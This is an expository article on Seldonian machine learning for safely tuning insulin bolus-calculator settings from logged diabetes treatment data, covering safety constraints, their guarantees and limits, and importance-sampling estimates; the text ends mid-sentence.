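# Seldonian learning of medical dosing policies from logged treatment data

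## Insulin dosing, logged data and the difficulty of putting safety into the reward

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning method with a built-in limit on the probability that it returns a harmful result. The user defines the harm and sets the limit. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, took the name from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In medicine, such an algorithm searches records of past treatment for a better way of choosing doses. It proposes a change only if the records show, at a confidence level the user sets beforehand, that the change will not worsen a chosen measure of harm. Otherwise the existing treatment continues. The main medical example in this work is deciding how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal.

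### High and low blood glucose

The hormone insulin lets muscle and fat cells take up glucose from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so glucose from food stays in the bloodstream. Without injected insulin, the patient dies within days or weeks. Patients therefore take basal insulin, which covers the body's background needs day and night, and a rapid-acting dose called a bolus, which counters the rise in glucose from a meal and is the only dose considered here.

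Hyperglycaemia is blood glucose that is too high, and hypoglycaemia is blood glucose that is too low. Bastani's master's thesis, *Model-Free Intelligent Diabetes Management Using Machine Learning* (2014), on which the later work builds, puts the acceptable range for a diabetic patient at 4 to 8 mmol/L (72 to 144 mg/dL). Hyperglycaemia does most of its damage over two to ten years, harming the nerves, kidneys and retina and raising the risk of heart disease. Hypoglycaemia, the main harm of too much insulin, can cause damage within hours. The brain depends on glucose, and as the level falls the patient may sweat, tremble and become confused, then lose consciousness or have a seizure. In rare cases, hypoglycaemia causes permanent brain damage or death. Thomas and colleagues add that severe episodes can triple the five-year mortality rate, and that repeated moderate episodes make patients less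 able to notice the next one coming, which is dangerous when driving.

Insulin can lower glucose but not raise it, and a dose cannot be removed once it is under the skin. A patient who has taken too much can only eat something and wait. Bastani compares the task to balancing a pole on a cart on a hill, with a controller that can push the cart in only one direction.

### The bolus formula

Most patients work out the dose with a short formula, often built into an insulin pump or a telephone application known as a bolus calculator:

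$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR} + \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{CF}$$

The first term covers the meal. CR, the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The second term corrects the present glucose level. CF, the correction factor, is the fall in blood glucose that one unit produces, in mg/dL per unit. (Thomas and colleagues print this unit upside down; the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a software tutorial on the same problem, has it right.)

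Suppose a patient is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, has a glucose level of 180 mg/dL and a target of 108 mg/dL, and uses CR = 10 and CF = 12. The meal dose is 60/10 = 6 units and the correction is (180 − 108)/12 = 6 units, so the total dose is 12 units. If the glucose level were 84 mg/dL instead, the correction would be −2 units and the total dose would be 4 units.

Both parameters are in the denominator, so a smaller value means more insulin. If a CR of 10 gives the 12 units needed to bring this patient back to 108 mg/dL, a CR of 6 gives 16 units. Each of the four extra units lowers blood glucose by another 12 mg/dL, leaving the patient at 60 mg/dL. An error of that size in CR is plausible, because Bastani gives 3 to 30 as the typical range across patients, and doctors cannot determine the right value from a person's age and weight.

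In practice the doctor starts with an informed guess and corrects it using a diary in which the patient records meals, glucose readings and injections. At the recommended rate of one visit every three to six months, the doctor can make two to four corrections a year, and far fewer where specialists are scarce. Bastani asked whether an algorithm could make the corrections from the diary instead. To explore the problem, he tested about 1,600 settings of CR and CF on one simulated patient and scored each by the glucose readings over nine days. The good settings formed a ridge, and scores fell steeply on the side of smaller CR, where the patient became hypoglycaemic. CR values between 4 and 7 scored about 19, close to the highest score, while a CR of 2 scored below 2.

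For this patient, CF hardly mattered once CR was about right. The Seldonian Toolkit includes a similar map for a different virtual patient in a different simulator, and it shows roughly the opposite, a strong dependence on CF and a weaker one on CR. Tuning a person's calculator from a map made for someone else would therefore be unwise.

### Treatment records as data

Bastani and his successors treat tuning CR and CF as a reinforcement learning problem. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm improves its decisions using scores for their consequences.

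A *policy* is a rule that turns what the patient or doctor knows into a dose. Here it is the bolus formula with particular numbers in it, so CR = 10 with CF = 12 is one policy and CR = 9 with CF = 12 is another. An *episode* is one run of treatment, which for insulin is one day of meals, injections and glucose readings. The *return* is a number that scores the episode, with higher being better. Because meals vary in size and timing, the same policy gives different returns on different days. The quantity of interest is therefore the *expected return*, the long-run average over days treated with that policy.

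The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the logged data, and it is also the treatment to improve. It can be a distribution over policies instead of a single setting. In the experiments, a doctor names a range for each parameter (the Seldonian Toolkit uses 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF), and each day's policy is drawn at random from within those ranges. An improved treatment would be a narrower distribution within the same ranges. Some variation of this kind is necessary, because a patient who has used CR = 10 every day for a year provides no direct evidence about CR = 8.

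Reinforcement learning algorithms usually learn by trial and error, adjusting their policy according to the rewards they observe. In one common method, which Bastani describes, the algorithm mostly follows its current policy but occasionally takes a random action in case it works better. A bad random move in a board game only loses the game, but a random insulin dose could harm the patient, because the best settings lie next to dangerous ones. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial warns that many of the policies an algorithm might try could be harmful or fatal.

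The alternative is off-policy learning, in which the algorithm uses existing episodes from the behaviour policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. No patient has to follow the new policy first. However, the estimate is indirect and can be poor when the new policy differs much from the behaviour policy.

### Simulated patients

Researchers also need to check whether an algorithm's proposals were in fact safe, and for that they use metabolic simulators, which are sets of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. The experimenter chooses a virtual patient, a meal schedule and a rule for injections, and the program computes the patient's glucose level through the day. Researchers can repeat a treatment thousands of times with new random meals and so measure its true expected return almost exactly, which they couldn't do with a real person.

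The best-known of these programs is the Type 1 Diabetes Metabolic Simulator (T1DMS), sold by The Epsilon Group and based on more than a decade of research at the universities of Padova and Virginia. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing, but not for trials on people. Bastani used a version with thirty virtual patients, each with their own metabolic parameters, and Thomas and colleagues ran their insulin experiments on a later version.

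Simglucose is an open-source Python approximation of the 2008 version of the same simulator. It also has thirty virtual patients and reports glucose every three minutes. The Seldonian Toolkit relies on simglucose but describes it as an imperfect approximation. Many of the virtual patients reach physically impossible glucose levels within hours at every reasonable setting of CR and CF, so the tutorial uses one of the steadier virtual adults.

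### One score for two dangers

Subtracting points from the return for high glucose, and more for low glucose, does not ensure that an algorithm maximising the return will be safe, because a single number can mislead. Haemoglobin A1C, the standard clinical measure of diabetes control, has this problem. It tracks a patient's average glucose over the past two to three months. Bastani points out that a patient may have a normal A1C and still pass out repeatedly, because spells of high glucose offset the low ones in the average.

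A return that penalises deviations in both directions is a clear improvement on that. Thomas and colleagues record glucose *g* at each minute of the day and average a penalty over the 1,441 readings:

$$\text{penalty}(g) = \begin{cases} (g-108)^2/1623 & \text{if } g < 108 \\ (g-108)^2/3246 & \text{if } g \ge 108 \end{cases}$$

The return for the day is the negative of this average. The penalty is zero at the target and grows with the square of the distance from it, and a deviation below the target is penalized twice as much as an equal deviation above. Even with this doubling, a minute at 54 mg/dL, well into hypoglycaemia, receives the same penalty as a minute at about 184 mg/dL, which is much less alarming.

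A patient who spends six hours of each day at 250 mg/dL and the rest on target has a return of −1.55. A more aggressive setting that brings those six hours down to 180 but adds one hour at 60 raises the return to −0.46. By this measure the second treatment is much better, even though it causes an hour of hypoglycaemia every day. An algorithm that chooses it is correctly maximising the return.

The natural response is to penalise lows more heavily, but the right weight depends on how this patient responds to insulin, which the doctor does not yet know. In this example, the penalty for lows would have to be almost twenty times larger for the first treatment to score higher. If the patient's highs had been at 200 instead of 250, a factor of a little over four would have been enough. If the weight is too heavy, the algorithm will accept years of high glucose to avoid trivial dips. There is also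 no accepted score. Bastani found none in the literature and devised his own, with a penalty that grows exponentially below 4 mmol/L and linearly above 8. The Seldonian Toolkit raises the distance below target to the fifth power (its printed formula omits the exponent, but its code includes it), so a minute at 54 mg/dL is penalised as much as one at about 315. The two scoring rules were designed for the same problem with the same aim, yet the high reading they treat as equivalent to 54 is 184 in one case and 315 in the other.

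Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier preprint of the 2019 work, that balancing a safety penalty against the main objective takes either deep knowledge of the domain or further data analysis. The published version gives an example from outside medicine, in which a program predicts the aptitude of job applicants and its user wants the average prediction error to differ by less than 0.1 between two groups. A penalty weight of about 4.9 achieves this. The researchers could find that weight only because they had invented the applicants and could generate a thousand new data sets to test each weight, whereas an ordinary user has only one data set.

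Weighted scores can still be useful for other trade-offs. High insulin levels over many years have some ill effects, and Thomas and colleagues regard a weighted compromise between using less insulin and keeping glucose near its target as quite reasonable, because the patient can properly give up a little of one for the other. They do not think an increase in hypoglycaemia should be traded in this way.

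Even with a perfect weight, the algorithm can only estimate the expected return from a limited number of days, and chance strongly affects that estimate. Suppose that a certain setting of CR and CF causes a serious low on one day in ten. The probability of a week without a low is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. If the records cover twenty such settings for a week each, nine or ten of them will probably show no lows. A heavier penalty would not reduce their scores, because there are no recorded lows to penalise. Searching for the best score makes the problem worse, because it tends to select settings that did well by chance.

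Conventional reinforcement learning can perform well at this task. Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, tested a conventional insulin controller on a simulator that the FDA accepts, and reported that hypoglycaemia took up 0.27 per cent of the time, or about four minutes a day. This good result is an average over a large group of virtual patients, but a doctor who is about to change one person's calculator needs to know the risk for that person, given only that person's records. When Thomas and colleagues had a conventional algorithm choose settings from one person's records, using the return described above with its double penalty for lows, it often proposed settings that made low glucose more common than under the original treatment.

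## The problem statement: improve one quantity without worsening another

The conventional algorithm that made low glucose more common was doing what its designer had built it to do. In the usual formulation, a machine-learning algorithm looks for

$$\arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta} f(\theta)$$

where θ is a policy, Θ is the set of policies under consideration and *f*(θ) is the expected return. Nothing in this expression mentions safety, or the fact that the algorithm has to estimate *f* from limited data. Thomas and colleagues replace it with what they call a Seldonian optimisation problem:

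$$\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here *D* is the logged data, such as ninety days of one patient's meals, injections and glucose readings. It is random, because the same patient on the same treatment could have eaten differently and produced different data. The algorithm *a* is a function that takes a data set and returns a policy, so *a*(*D*) is the policy it returns when given *D*. The set 𝒜 contains all the algorithms that the designer considers. The function *g* measures how undesirable a policy is, and any value above zero is unacceptable. The number δ is the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. The function *f* now scores algorithms instead of policies. A natural choice for dosing is the average quality of the policies that the algorithm returns over all the data sets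 it might receive.

A researcher carries out the search over 𝒜, and has to design an algorithm that will meet the constraint without having seen any patient's data or knowing which *g* and δ a doctor will later choose. Thomas and colleagues present this as shifting responsibility from the user, who may know a lot about diabetes but little about statistics, to the algorithm's designer.

### Why the constraint applies to the algorithm

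Requiring each policy to be safe with probability 1 − δ would not help the doctor, because the safety of a given policy is not random. For a given patient, the setting CR = 8 with CF = 12 either increases hypoglycaemia or does not, so the probability that it is safe is either 0 or 1, though nobody knows which. The requirement then amounts to "choose the best of the safe policies", which the doctor cannot do without knowing which policies are safe.

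Another formulation admits every policy that the data support with 95 per cent confidence, then chooses the best of those. Because the choice follows many tests, the chance of an unsafe result can be much higher than 5 per cent. Suppose that an algorithm tests twenty settings, all slightly worse than the existing treatment, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of looking safe by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the algorithm will then return an unsafe policy. In general, Thomas and colleagues show in the 2017 preprint that the probability of an unsafe result under this formulation can be as high as δ times the number of policies, up to a maximum of 1. The Seldonian constraint avoids this because it applies to *a*(*D*), the policy that the algorithm returns after its search.

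An older technique called chance-constrained programming also has a δ and a probability in its constraint, but it limits the probability that a given solution causes harm once in use. It usually requires the user to know the probability distribution of the conditions the solution will meet. A Seldonian constraint limits the probability that the data lead the algorithm to an unacceptable solution. Both probabilities can appear in one problem. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a program classifies tumours, and the user calls a solution acceptable if it misses a malignant tumour at most 0.1 per cent of the time. That 0.1 per cent is part of the definition of *g*, while δ limits the probability that the training data produce a classifier that exceeds it.

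### The safety constraint for insulin

For dosing, each episode *H* receives two scores. The primary return *r*(*H*) measures the main objective, such as closeness to the glucose target. The auxiliary return *r*′(*H*) measures safety alone, and again higher is better. If θ₀ is the behaviour policy, the requirement that a new policy θ be no worse for safety is

$$E[r'(H)\mid\theta]\ \ge\ E[r'(H)\mid\theta_0]$$

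Subtracting the left side from both sides gives the form that Thomas and colleagues use, in which a positive value means that the new policy is worse:

$$g(\theta) = E[r'(H)\mid\theta_0] - E[r'(H)\mid\theta]$$

In the simplest version, a day scores −1 if hypoglycaemia occurs and 0 if it does not, so the expected auxiliary return is minus the fraction of days with hypoglycaemia. Suppose the existing settings cause hypoglycaemia on 10 per cent of days. New settings that cause it on 6 per cent of days have *g* = −0.10 + 0.06 = −0.04 and meet the constraint, while settings that cause it on 13 per cent have *g* = −0.10 + 0.13 = 0.03 and violate it.

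A doctor may prefer a fixed limit to a comparison with the existing treatment. The constraint function is then

$$g(\theta) = c - E[r'(H)\mid\theta]$$

where *c* is the lowest acceptable expected auxiliary return. A limit of one day in twenty corresponds to *c* = −0.05. The setting with lows on 6 per cent of days now fails, with *g* = 0.01, although it is a clear improvement on the treatment the patient has. The comparative form has the opposite weakness. If the doctor's initial settings cause a low on three days in ten, it only rules out policies that are worse than that.

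Neither form requires the user to know which doses are dangerous. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website that explains the framework to non-specialists, describes a medical researcher who marks the traces of a patient's blood glucose that fall below the threshold for hypoglycaemia. Those marks are enough to define *r*′, even if the researcher does not know which values of CR and CF produced the bad traces or would produce more of them. In their insulin experiments, Thomas and colleagues use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label, with particularly large penalties for dangerously low readings.

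This is an advantage over the penalty weights discussed earlier, whose correct values depend on how the patient responds to insulin. A doctor can judge a limit of one low day in twenty without analysing any data. However, Thomas and colleagues state that the framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. For example, a constraint on lows does not protect against long spells of high glucose. The user would have to add a constraint for those, and the researchers also implemented one on the average time a patient spends hyperglycaemic.

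### What δ = 0.05 means

Suppose a doctor ran the algorithm separately on a thousand versions of one patient's three-month diary, all produced under the same treatment and differing only by chance. If δ = 0.05, no more than about fifty of the runs should return a policy that violates the safety constraint. The rest would return either a policy that satisfies the constraint or no policy.

δ limits the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that violates the constraint, not the number of bad days a policy causes. In the example above, a policy that causes a low on 9 per cent of days satisfies the constraint, so if the algorithm returned that policy for all thousand diaries, its violation rate would be zero. UMass Amherst describes the user as setting the maximum probability of undesirable behaviour, which a reader could take to mean the probability of a hypoglycaemic episode.

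δ also does not limit the proportion of patients who come to harm. If a hospital derives a single policy from pooled records and the data happen to be misleading, the resulting violation affects everyone treated under that policy. Even an acceptable policy may harm some patients while it helps others, since *g* is an average. A policy that slightly increases hypoglycaemia also counts as one violation, the same as a policy that greatly increases it.

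A doctor who has just received a new policy would probably like to know how likely that particular policy is to be unsafe, but the guarantee does not answer that question either. Suppose the algorithm returns nothing for 900 of the thousand diaries, and 50 of the 100 policies it does return violate the constraint. Half of the returned policies are unsafe, but the violation rate over all the diaries is 5 per cent, as required. In the extreme case where every alternative to the existing treatment causes more lows, every policy the algorithm returns is unsafe, and the guarantee ensures only that it seldom returns one.

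If δ were zero, the algorithm could never recommend a change of dose, because no finite diary is enough to be certain that the new dose will not increase hypoglycaemia.

### No Solution Found

When the data do not support any change, a Seldonian algorithm returns the output No Solution Found, or NSF, and the patient stays on the existing treatment. To fit this into the mathematics, Thomas and colleagues add NSF to the set of possible outputs and stipulate that *g*(NSF) ≤ 0, so it never counts as a violation. (The 2017 preprint has the inequality the wrong way round, which would make every NSF a violation. The 2019 supplement corrects it.)

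The stipulation is literally true for the comparative form of the constraint, because the existing treatment is no worse than itself and *g*(θ₀) = 0, but it may be false for a fixed limit. If the patient already has lows on 10 per cent of days and the limit is 5 per cent, an algorithm that returns NSF meets its formal constraint but leaves the patient on a treatment that breaks the limit.

The stipulation also means that an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF is Seldonian for any *g* and any δ. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the objective *f* to give such an algorithm a low score. A violation rate of zero therefore means little unless readers also know how often the algorithm returned a new policy and how much those policies improved the treatment. The 2019 paper reports all three for its insulin experiments.

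An NSF does not show why the search failed. The diary may be too short or δ too strict, or no policy in the search may satisfy the constraint, in which case more data will not help. Three months of insulin treatment provide about ninety episodes, whereas the same researchers had records of 43,303 students when they predicted university grades. In that study, which limited the difference in average error between men and women, their algorithms never returned NSF at δ = 0.05.

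The framework is also a poor fit for problems that require a new decision regardless of the data. Dosing usually doesn't have this problem, because the doctor's current settings can be kept.

### The main objective has no guarantee of its own

Finding the algorithm that maximises *f* is generally intractable. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints while attempting to maximise *f*. The attempt does not have to succeed, so a policy can satisfy the safety constraints and still be a worse treatment than the one it replaces.

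The simplest way to avoid hypoglycaemia is to inject less insulin. With CR = 30, a meal of 60 g calls for 2 units instead of the 6 that CR = 10 would give. For a patient who needs 6, CR = 30 would probably reduce hypoglycaemia and so easily satisfy the safety constraint, while leaving glucose high after every meal. The algorithm relies on its estimate of the primary return to avoid such a policy, and that estimate can be wrong.

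A user who wants a guarantee of improvement, or at least of no deterioration, can add it as a second constraint:

$$g_2(\theta) = E[r(H)\mid\theta_0] - E[r(H)\mid\theta]$$

The general form of the problem allows any number of constraints, each with its own δ, and the guarantee applies to each one separately. With two constraints at δ = 0.05, at least one could therefore fail on up to 10 per cent of data sets. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the user can set each δ to 0.025, or combine the two into a single function that equals 0 when both conditions hold and 1 otherwise, as the preprint suggests. Both options require more evidence, so NSF will be more common.

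The objective *f* can still include penalty weights. Thomas and colleagues did this in their work on grade prediction, adding a weighted penalty for unfairness to the objective while keeping the constraint. A poor choice of weight may then reduce accuracy or lead to NSF, but the limit on violations still applies. A dosing algorithm could use the same method to favour policies that reduce lows by more than the constraint requires.

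The guarantee on the main objective came first. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used confidence bounds to ensure that a new policy was unlikely to have a lower expected return than a chosen baseline. The 2019 paper credits that work with starting this line of research and describes such methods as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms that allow only one definition of undesirable behaviour, a fall in the primary objective.

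For insulin, that definition is too narrow. In the earlier example, a more aggressive setting raised the daily return but added an hour of hypoglycaemia each day. With enough data, an algorithm that only guards against a lower primary return would accept that change. When *r*′ is separate from *r*, the added hour counts against the new setting no matter how much the rest of the day improves.

### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

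To satisfy the constraint, an algorithm needs a confidence bound, which is a limit that the true value of *g* is unlikely to exceed given the data. Some bounds, such as the one from Hoeffding's inequality, hold for almost any distribution of outcomes if the user can verify a few mild conditions. An algorithm that relies only on such bounds can be Seldonian in the strict sense. But because these bounds must allow for very unusual distributions, they are conservative and may require far more data than a patient could ever supply.

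Other bounds, such as those from Student's *t*-test, are tighter because they make an additional assumption, typically that an average of many observations is normally distributed. This is only approximately true for real data. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an assumption quasi-Seldonian, and its probability of violating the constraint should be less than or approximately equal to δ. They point out that medical research relies on the same approximations, even where the risks are high.

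The distinction between Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms depends on designers being open about their assumptions. A designer could make a quasi-Seldonian algorithm appear strictly Seldonian by declaring that it is only for data whose averages are exactly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues disallow this when the problems people will use the algorithm for do not meet that condition. They also warn that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and ask designers to state them.

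The main text of the 2019 article calls the insulin algorithm Seldonian throughout, but the supplement that describes it uses the term quasi-Seldonian. The algorithm's 5 per cent figure is therefore approximate, and its accuracy depends on the data.

Thomas and colleagues mention a weaker standard for users with very little data. An algorithm could return a solution unless someone could show from the same data, with high confidence, that it was harmful. This would reverse the burden of proof. With a short enough diary, almost any dose would pass, and the researchers say such weaker variants do not provide satisfying guarantees.

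### Limits on expected harm

A more familiar way to keep safety separate from reward in reinforcement learning is the *constrained* Markov decision process. A standard Markov decision process models sequential decisions in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the situation that follows. The constrained version adds a cost and an upper limit on its expected total. For insulin, the problem could be to maximise the expected primary return while keeping lows to no more than 5 per cent of days.

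This constraint is the same condition on the policy as *g*(θ) ≤ 0 with a fixed limit, but it doesn't refer to data. It applies to the true expected cost, which a researcher can compute from a complete model of the patient but a doctor has to estimate. Suppose an algorithm uses the estimate in place of the true value, and a setting causes lows on 7 per cent of days. If days are independent, about 24 per cent of ninety-day diaries kept on that setting would record four or fewer days with lows, and the setting would appear to meet the limit. A designer can add a confidence bound to a constrained Markov decision process, and the Seldonian problem is one way of stating what that bound must achieve.

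*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for estimation error but offers a different guarantee. Its method combines a policy already known to be safe with a new one optimised for reward, and limits how much likelier any action can be under the combined policy than under the safe one. Using data from the safe policy, the method starts with a very tight limit and relaxes it step by step, as long as a cautious estimate of the expected loss stays below a level α that the user chooses.

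The theorem bounds the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration data and future cases. The bound equals α plus a term that grows as the chosen limit becomes more sensitive to any single observation. The theorem assumes exact weights for the logged data, but these require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice. In that respect their method resembles a quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

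Either guarantee can hold while the other fails. Suppose the limit is lows on 5 per cent of days, ignoring the extra sensitivity term. If nine data sets out of ten lead to a policy with lows on 2 per cent of days and the tenth leads to one with lows on 32 per cent, the average is exactly 5 per cent, which satisfies the conformal guarantee. But 10 per cent of data sets lead to a violation, and a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 allows at most 5 per cent. Now suppose that 96 per cent of data sets lead to a policy with lows on 5 per cent of days and the other 4 per cent to one with lows on half of all days. The Seldonian constraint holds, but the average is 6.8 per cent, so the conformal bound fails. Prinster and colleagues agree that neither kind of guarantee is simply stronger than the other.

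A bound on the average usually lets a method do more with the same data than a high-probability bound does. Prinster and colleagues tested a related method of their own, also with a guarantee in expectation, by using it to remove false claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept at least as many true claims as an alternative with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more. The experiment did not involve dosing, so it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be for insulin.

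Prinster and colleagues say that Seldonian algorithms and conformal policy control differ most in how they handle an unsafe policy. A Seldonian algorithm certifies the policy it returns, but it cannot take an unsafe policy from elsewhere and make it safe. Conformal policy control can, by moving the policy towards a safe one until the estimated risk is acceptable. However, the safe policy it starts from must already have an expected loss below α. The comparative Seldonian constraint doesn't require this, which matters for a patient whose current treatment causes too many lows.

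Prinster and colleagues consider their guarantee natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular case. A patient who receives a new bolus calculator may use it for months before the next appointment. If that calculator is bad, a low average over the calculators that other diaries might have produced does little to help that patient. For that kind of decision, a limit on how often the algorithm returns a bad calculator seems more useful.

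## Estimating an untried dosing policy from past treatment

To check the safety constraint, an algorithm needs the expected auxiliary returns of the behaviour policy and of a new policy that nobody has tried. The first is easy to estimate by averaging the auxiliary returns over the logged days, because the patient was treated under the behaviour policy on those days. The algorithm has to estimate the second from the same days.

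One way to estimate how well an untried policy would perform is to fit a model of the patient to the records and run the policy on the model. Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that such estimates vary little from one data set to the next, but can be wrong by an amount that is hard to work out from the data. This makes them a poor basis for a guarantee, because a confidence bound around a biased estimate applies to the biased value rather than the policy's true performance. Importance sampling avoids this problem by reweighting the logged episodes instead of modeling the patient.

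### Reweighting the logged days

Suppose a doctor assigns CR = 8 to a random half of the days and CR = 10 to the rest. The diary has 50 days at each setting, and lows occur on 30 per cent of the days at CR = 8 and 10 per cent of the days at CR = 10. Each day with a low scores −1, as before, so the average auxiliary return is −0.20.

A new policy would use CR = 10 on 80 per cent of days. A day at CR = 10 is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely as before, and a day at CR = 8 is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. Multiplying each day's score by its ratio and averaging over all 100 days gives

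$$\frac{50\times1.6\times(-0.10)\;+\;50\times0.4\times(-0.30)}{100} = -0.14$$

So the new policy should cause lows on about 14 per cent of days, although the patient has never followed it. For *n* logged episodes, the general formula is

$$\hat J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(H_i\mid\theta)}{p(H_i\mid\theta_0)}\;r(H_i)$$

where *p*(*H*|θ) is the probability of the whole episode under policy θ, and θ₀ is the behaviour policy. The same formula works for the auxiliary return, with *r*′ in place of *r*.

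The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many diaries kept under the old treatment. The proof takes one line, because the old probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_h p(h\mid\theta_0)\,\frac{p(h\mid\theta)}{p(h\mid\theta_0)}\,r(h)=\sum_h p(h\mid\theta)\,r(h)=E[r(H)\mid\theta]$$

Nobody knows the probability of a whole day of meals, doses and glucose readings, but the algorithm only needs the ratio. The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor: how likely the policy was to choose each dose, and how likely the patient's body was to respond as it did. The patient's responses have the same probabilities under both policies once the dose is fixed, so they cancel too. The dosing probabilities are all that remain:

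$$\frac{p(h\mid\theta)}{p(h\mid\theta_0)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\theta}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here *s*ₜ is the information recorded about the patient before dose *t*, *a*ₜ is the dose, and π is the probability that the policy chooses that dose.

### What has to be true

The support of the new policy must lie within the support of the old one. Suppose the new policy uses CR = 7 on a fifth of days, and the doctor never assigned it. The diary has no days at that setting, so that fifth adds nothing to the sum. For insulin this error is dangerous because it makes the new policy look safer than it is. Zero is the best possible return, so leaving those days out has the same effect as scoring them all as perfect. If CR = 7 causes lows on 60 per cent of days, the estimate understates the rate of lows by 12 percentage points.

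*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a small but positive probability satisfies this condition and can still leave the estimate useless. If the doctor assigns a setting on one day in a hundred and the new policy would use it on half of days, the ratio is 50. A ninety-day diary then has a 40 per cent chance of containing no such day, and if it contains one, that day counts fifty times.

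The algorithm also needs the old policy's probability of choosing each dose. If the doctor in the first example had really assigned CR = 10 on 40 per cent of days, the correct weight would be 2, not 1.6.

The estimate requires that nothing outside the record influences both the dose and the outcome. If a patient takes less insulin before exercise but doesn't record the exercise, small doses will appear to cause low blood sugar in the diary. The cancellation above then fails because the patient's response depends on the exercise as well as the recorded state and the dose. Reweighting cannot correct this, even with a longer diary.

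Jiang and Li also require that the new policy not depend on the episodes the algorithm uses to evaluate it, because a search tends to pick settings that did well by chance in those episodes.

### Long episodes

A day's treatment may involve three or four injections, and a hospital stay may involve dozens of dosing decisions. The weight given to a stay is the product of the ratios for its decisions. If a clinician chooses between two doses with equal probability at each step, and the new policy prefers one of them with probability 0.75, the ratio is 1.5 when the clinician chose the preferred dose and 0.5 otherwise. A stay with twenty decisions has a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, if the clinician chose the preferred dose every time, and about 0.06 if the clinician chose it ten times.

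The average weight is still 1, so the estimate remains unbiased, but very few patients determine it. In a thousand such stays, about six will have sixteen or more matching choices, and on average those six account for 41 per cent of the total weight. If one of them went badly for unrelated reasons, the new policy will look harmful. This happens even though the two policies in this example are not very different. Jiang and Li note that the variance of importance sampling can easily grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

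Part of this variance is unnecessary. A glucose reading taken after the third dose cannot depend on the fourth, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. *Per-decision importance sampling* splits the return into the rewards *r*ₜ that arrive along the way and weights each by the ratios up to that point:

$$\hat J_{PD}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{u=1}^{t}\rho_{u}^{(i)}\right) r_t^{(i)}$$

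where ρ is the ratio for a single dose. With ratios of 1.5, the reward after the third dose has a weight of 3.4 instead of 3,325. The estimate stays unbiased and usually varies less. It gains nothing if the only reward comes at the end, as when the score is whether the patient left hospital alive.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes. The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest returns in the data. The ordinary estimate can fall outside that range. For example, if auxiliary returns run from −1 to 0, a single stay with a return of −1 and a weight of 3,325 among a thousand stays contributes −3.3 to the ordinary estimate, even though the average return cannot be below −1.

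Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance, often by a lot, but introduces a bias. With only one logged episode, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that episode's return whatever the new policy is, so it estimates the performance of the behaviour policy instead. The bias disappears as episodes accumulate, but in a short record it pulls the estimate towards the behaviour policy's performance. This is a problem for a safety check because a new policy that causes more lows than the behaviour policy looks safer than it is.

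The two devices can be combined, and Jiang and Li report that researchers consider the combination the most practical estimator in this family. However, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning from logged data, concludes that the combined estimator varies too much to be useful in many practical problems.

### One setting per day

The insulin experiments avoid long products of ratios by treating each day's choice of CR and CF as one decision. A computer draws both values once a day, and the bolus formula then determines every dose, so each day has a single ratio however many meals it contains.

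Thomas and colleagues' second reason for searching among narrower ranges instead of single settings is that the user can see which settings the algorithm could deploy. For example, a doctor who allows CR from 8.5 to 11 knows that the patient will never get a CR of 7.

This arrangement satisfies the conditions above by design. The new range lies within the doctor's range. The computer drew the setting, so the probabilities are known exactly, and it ignored exercise, illness and mood, so no hidden factor can affect both the setting and the outcome. The estimate remains valid even if the patient sometimes eats a snack instead of trusting the calculator, provided they would behave the same way under the new range. The drawback is that the patient has to accept a slightly different calculator every morning.

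The ratio is easy to compute when both distributions are uniform. Thomas and colleagues used a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, an area of 12.5, so the old density is 1/12.5 = 0.08 everywhere in that range. A new distribution over a quarter of that area has a density of 0.32, so the ratio is 0.32/0.08 = 4 for days with CR and CF values inside the smaller range and 0 for all other days.

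Now take 180 days of data. On average 45 of them fall inside the sub-range, but suppose that 50 do. Suppose also that all 50 were identical, each with a return of −1. Any sensible person would put the expected return at −1. Ordinary importance sampling gives

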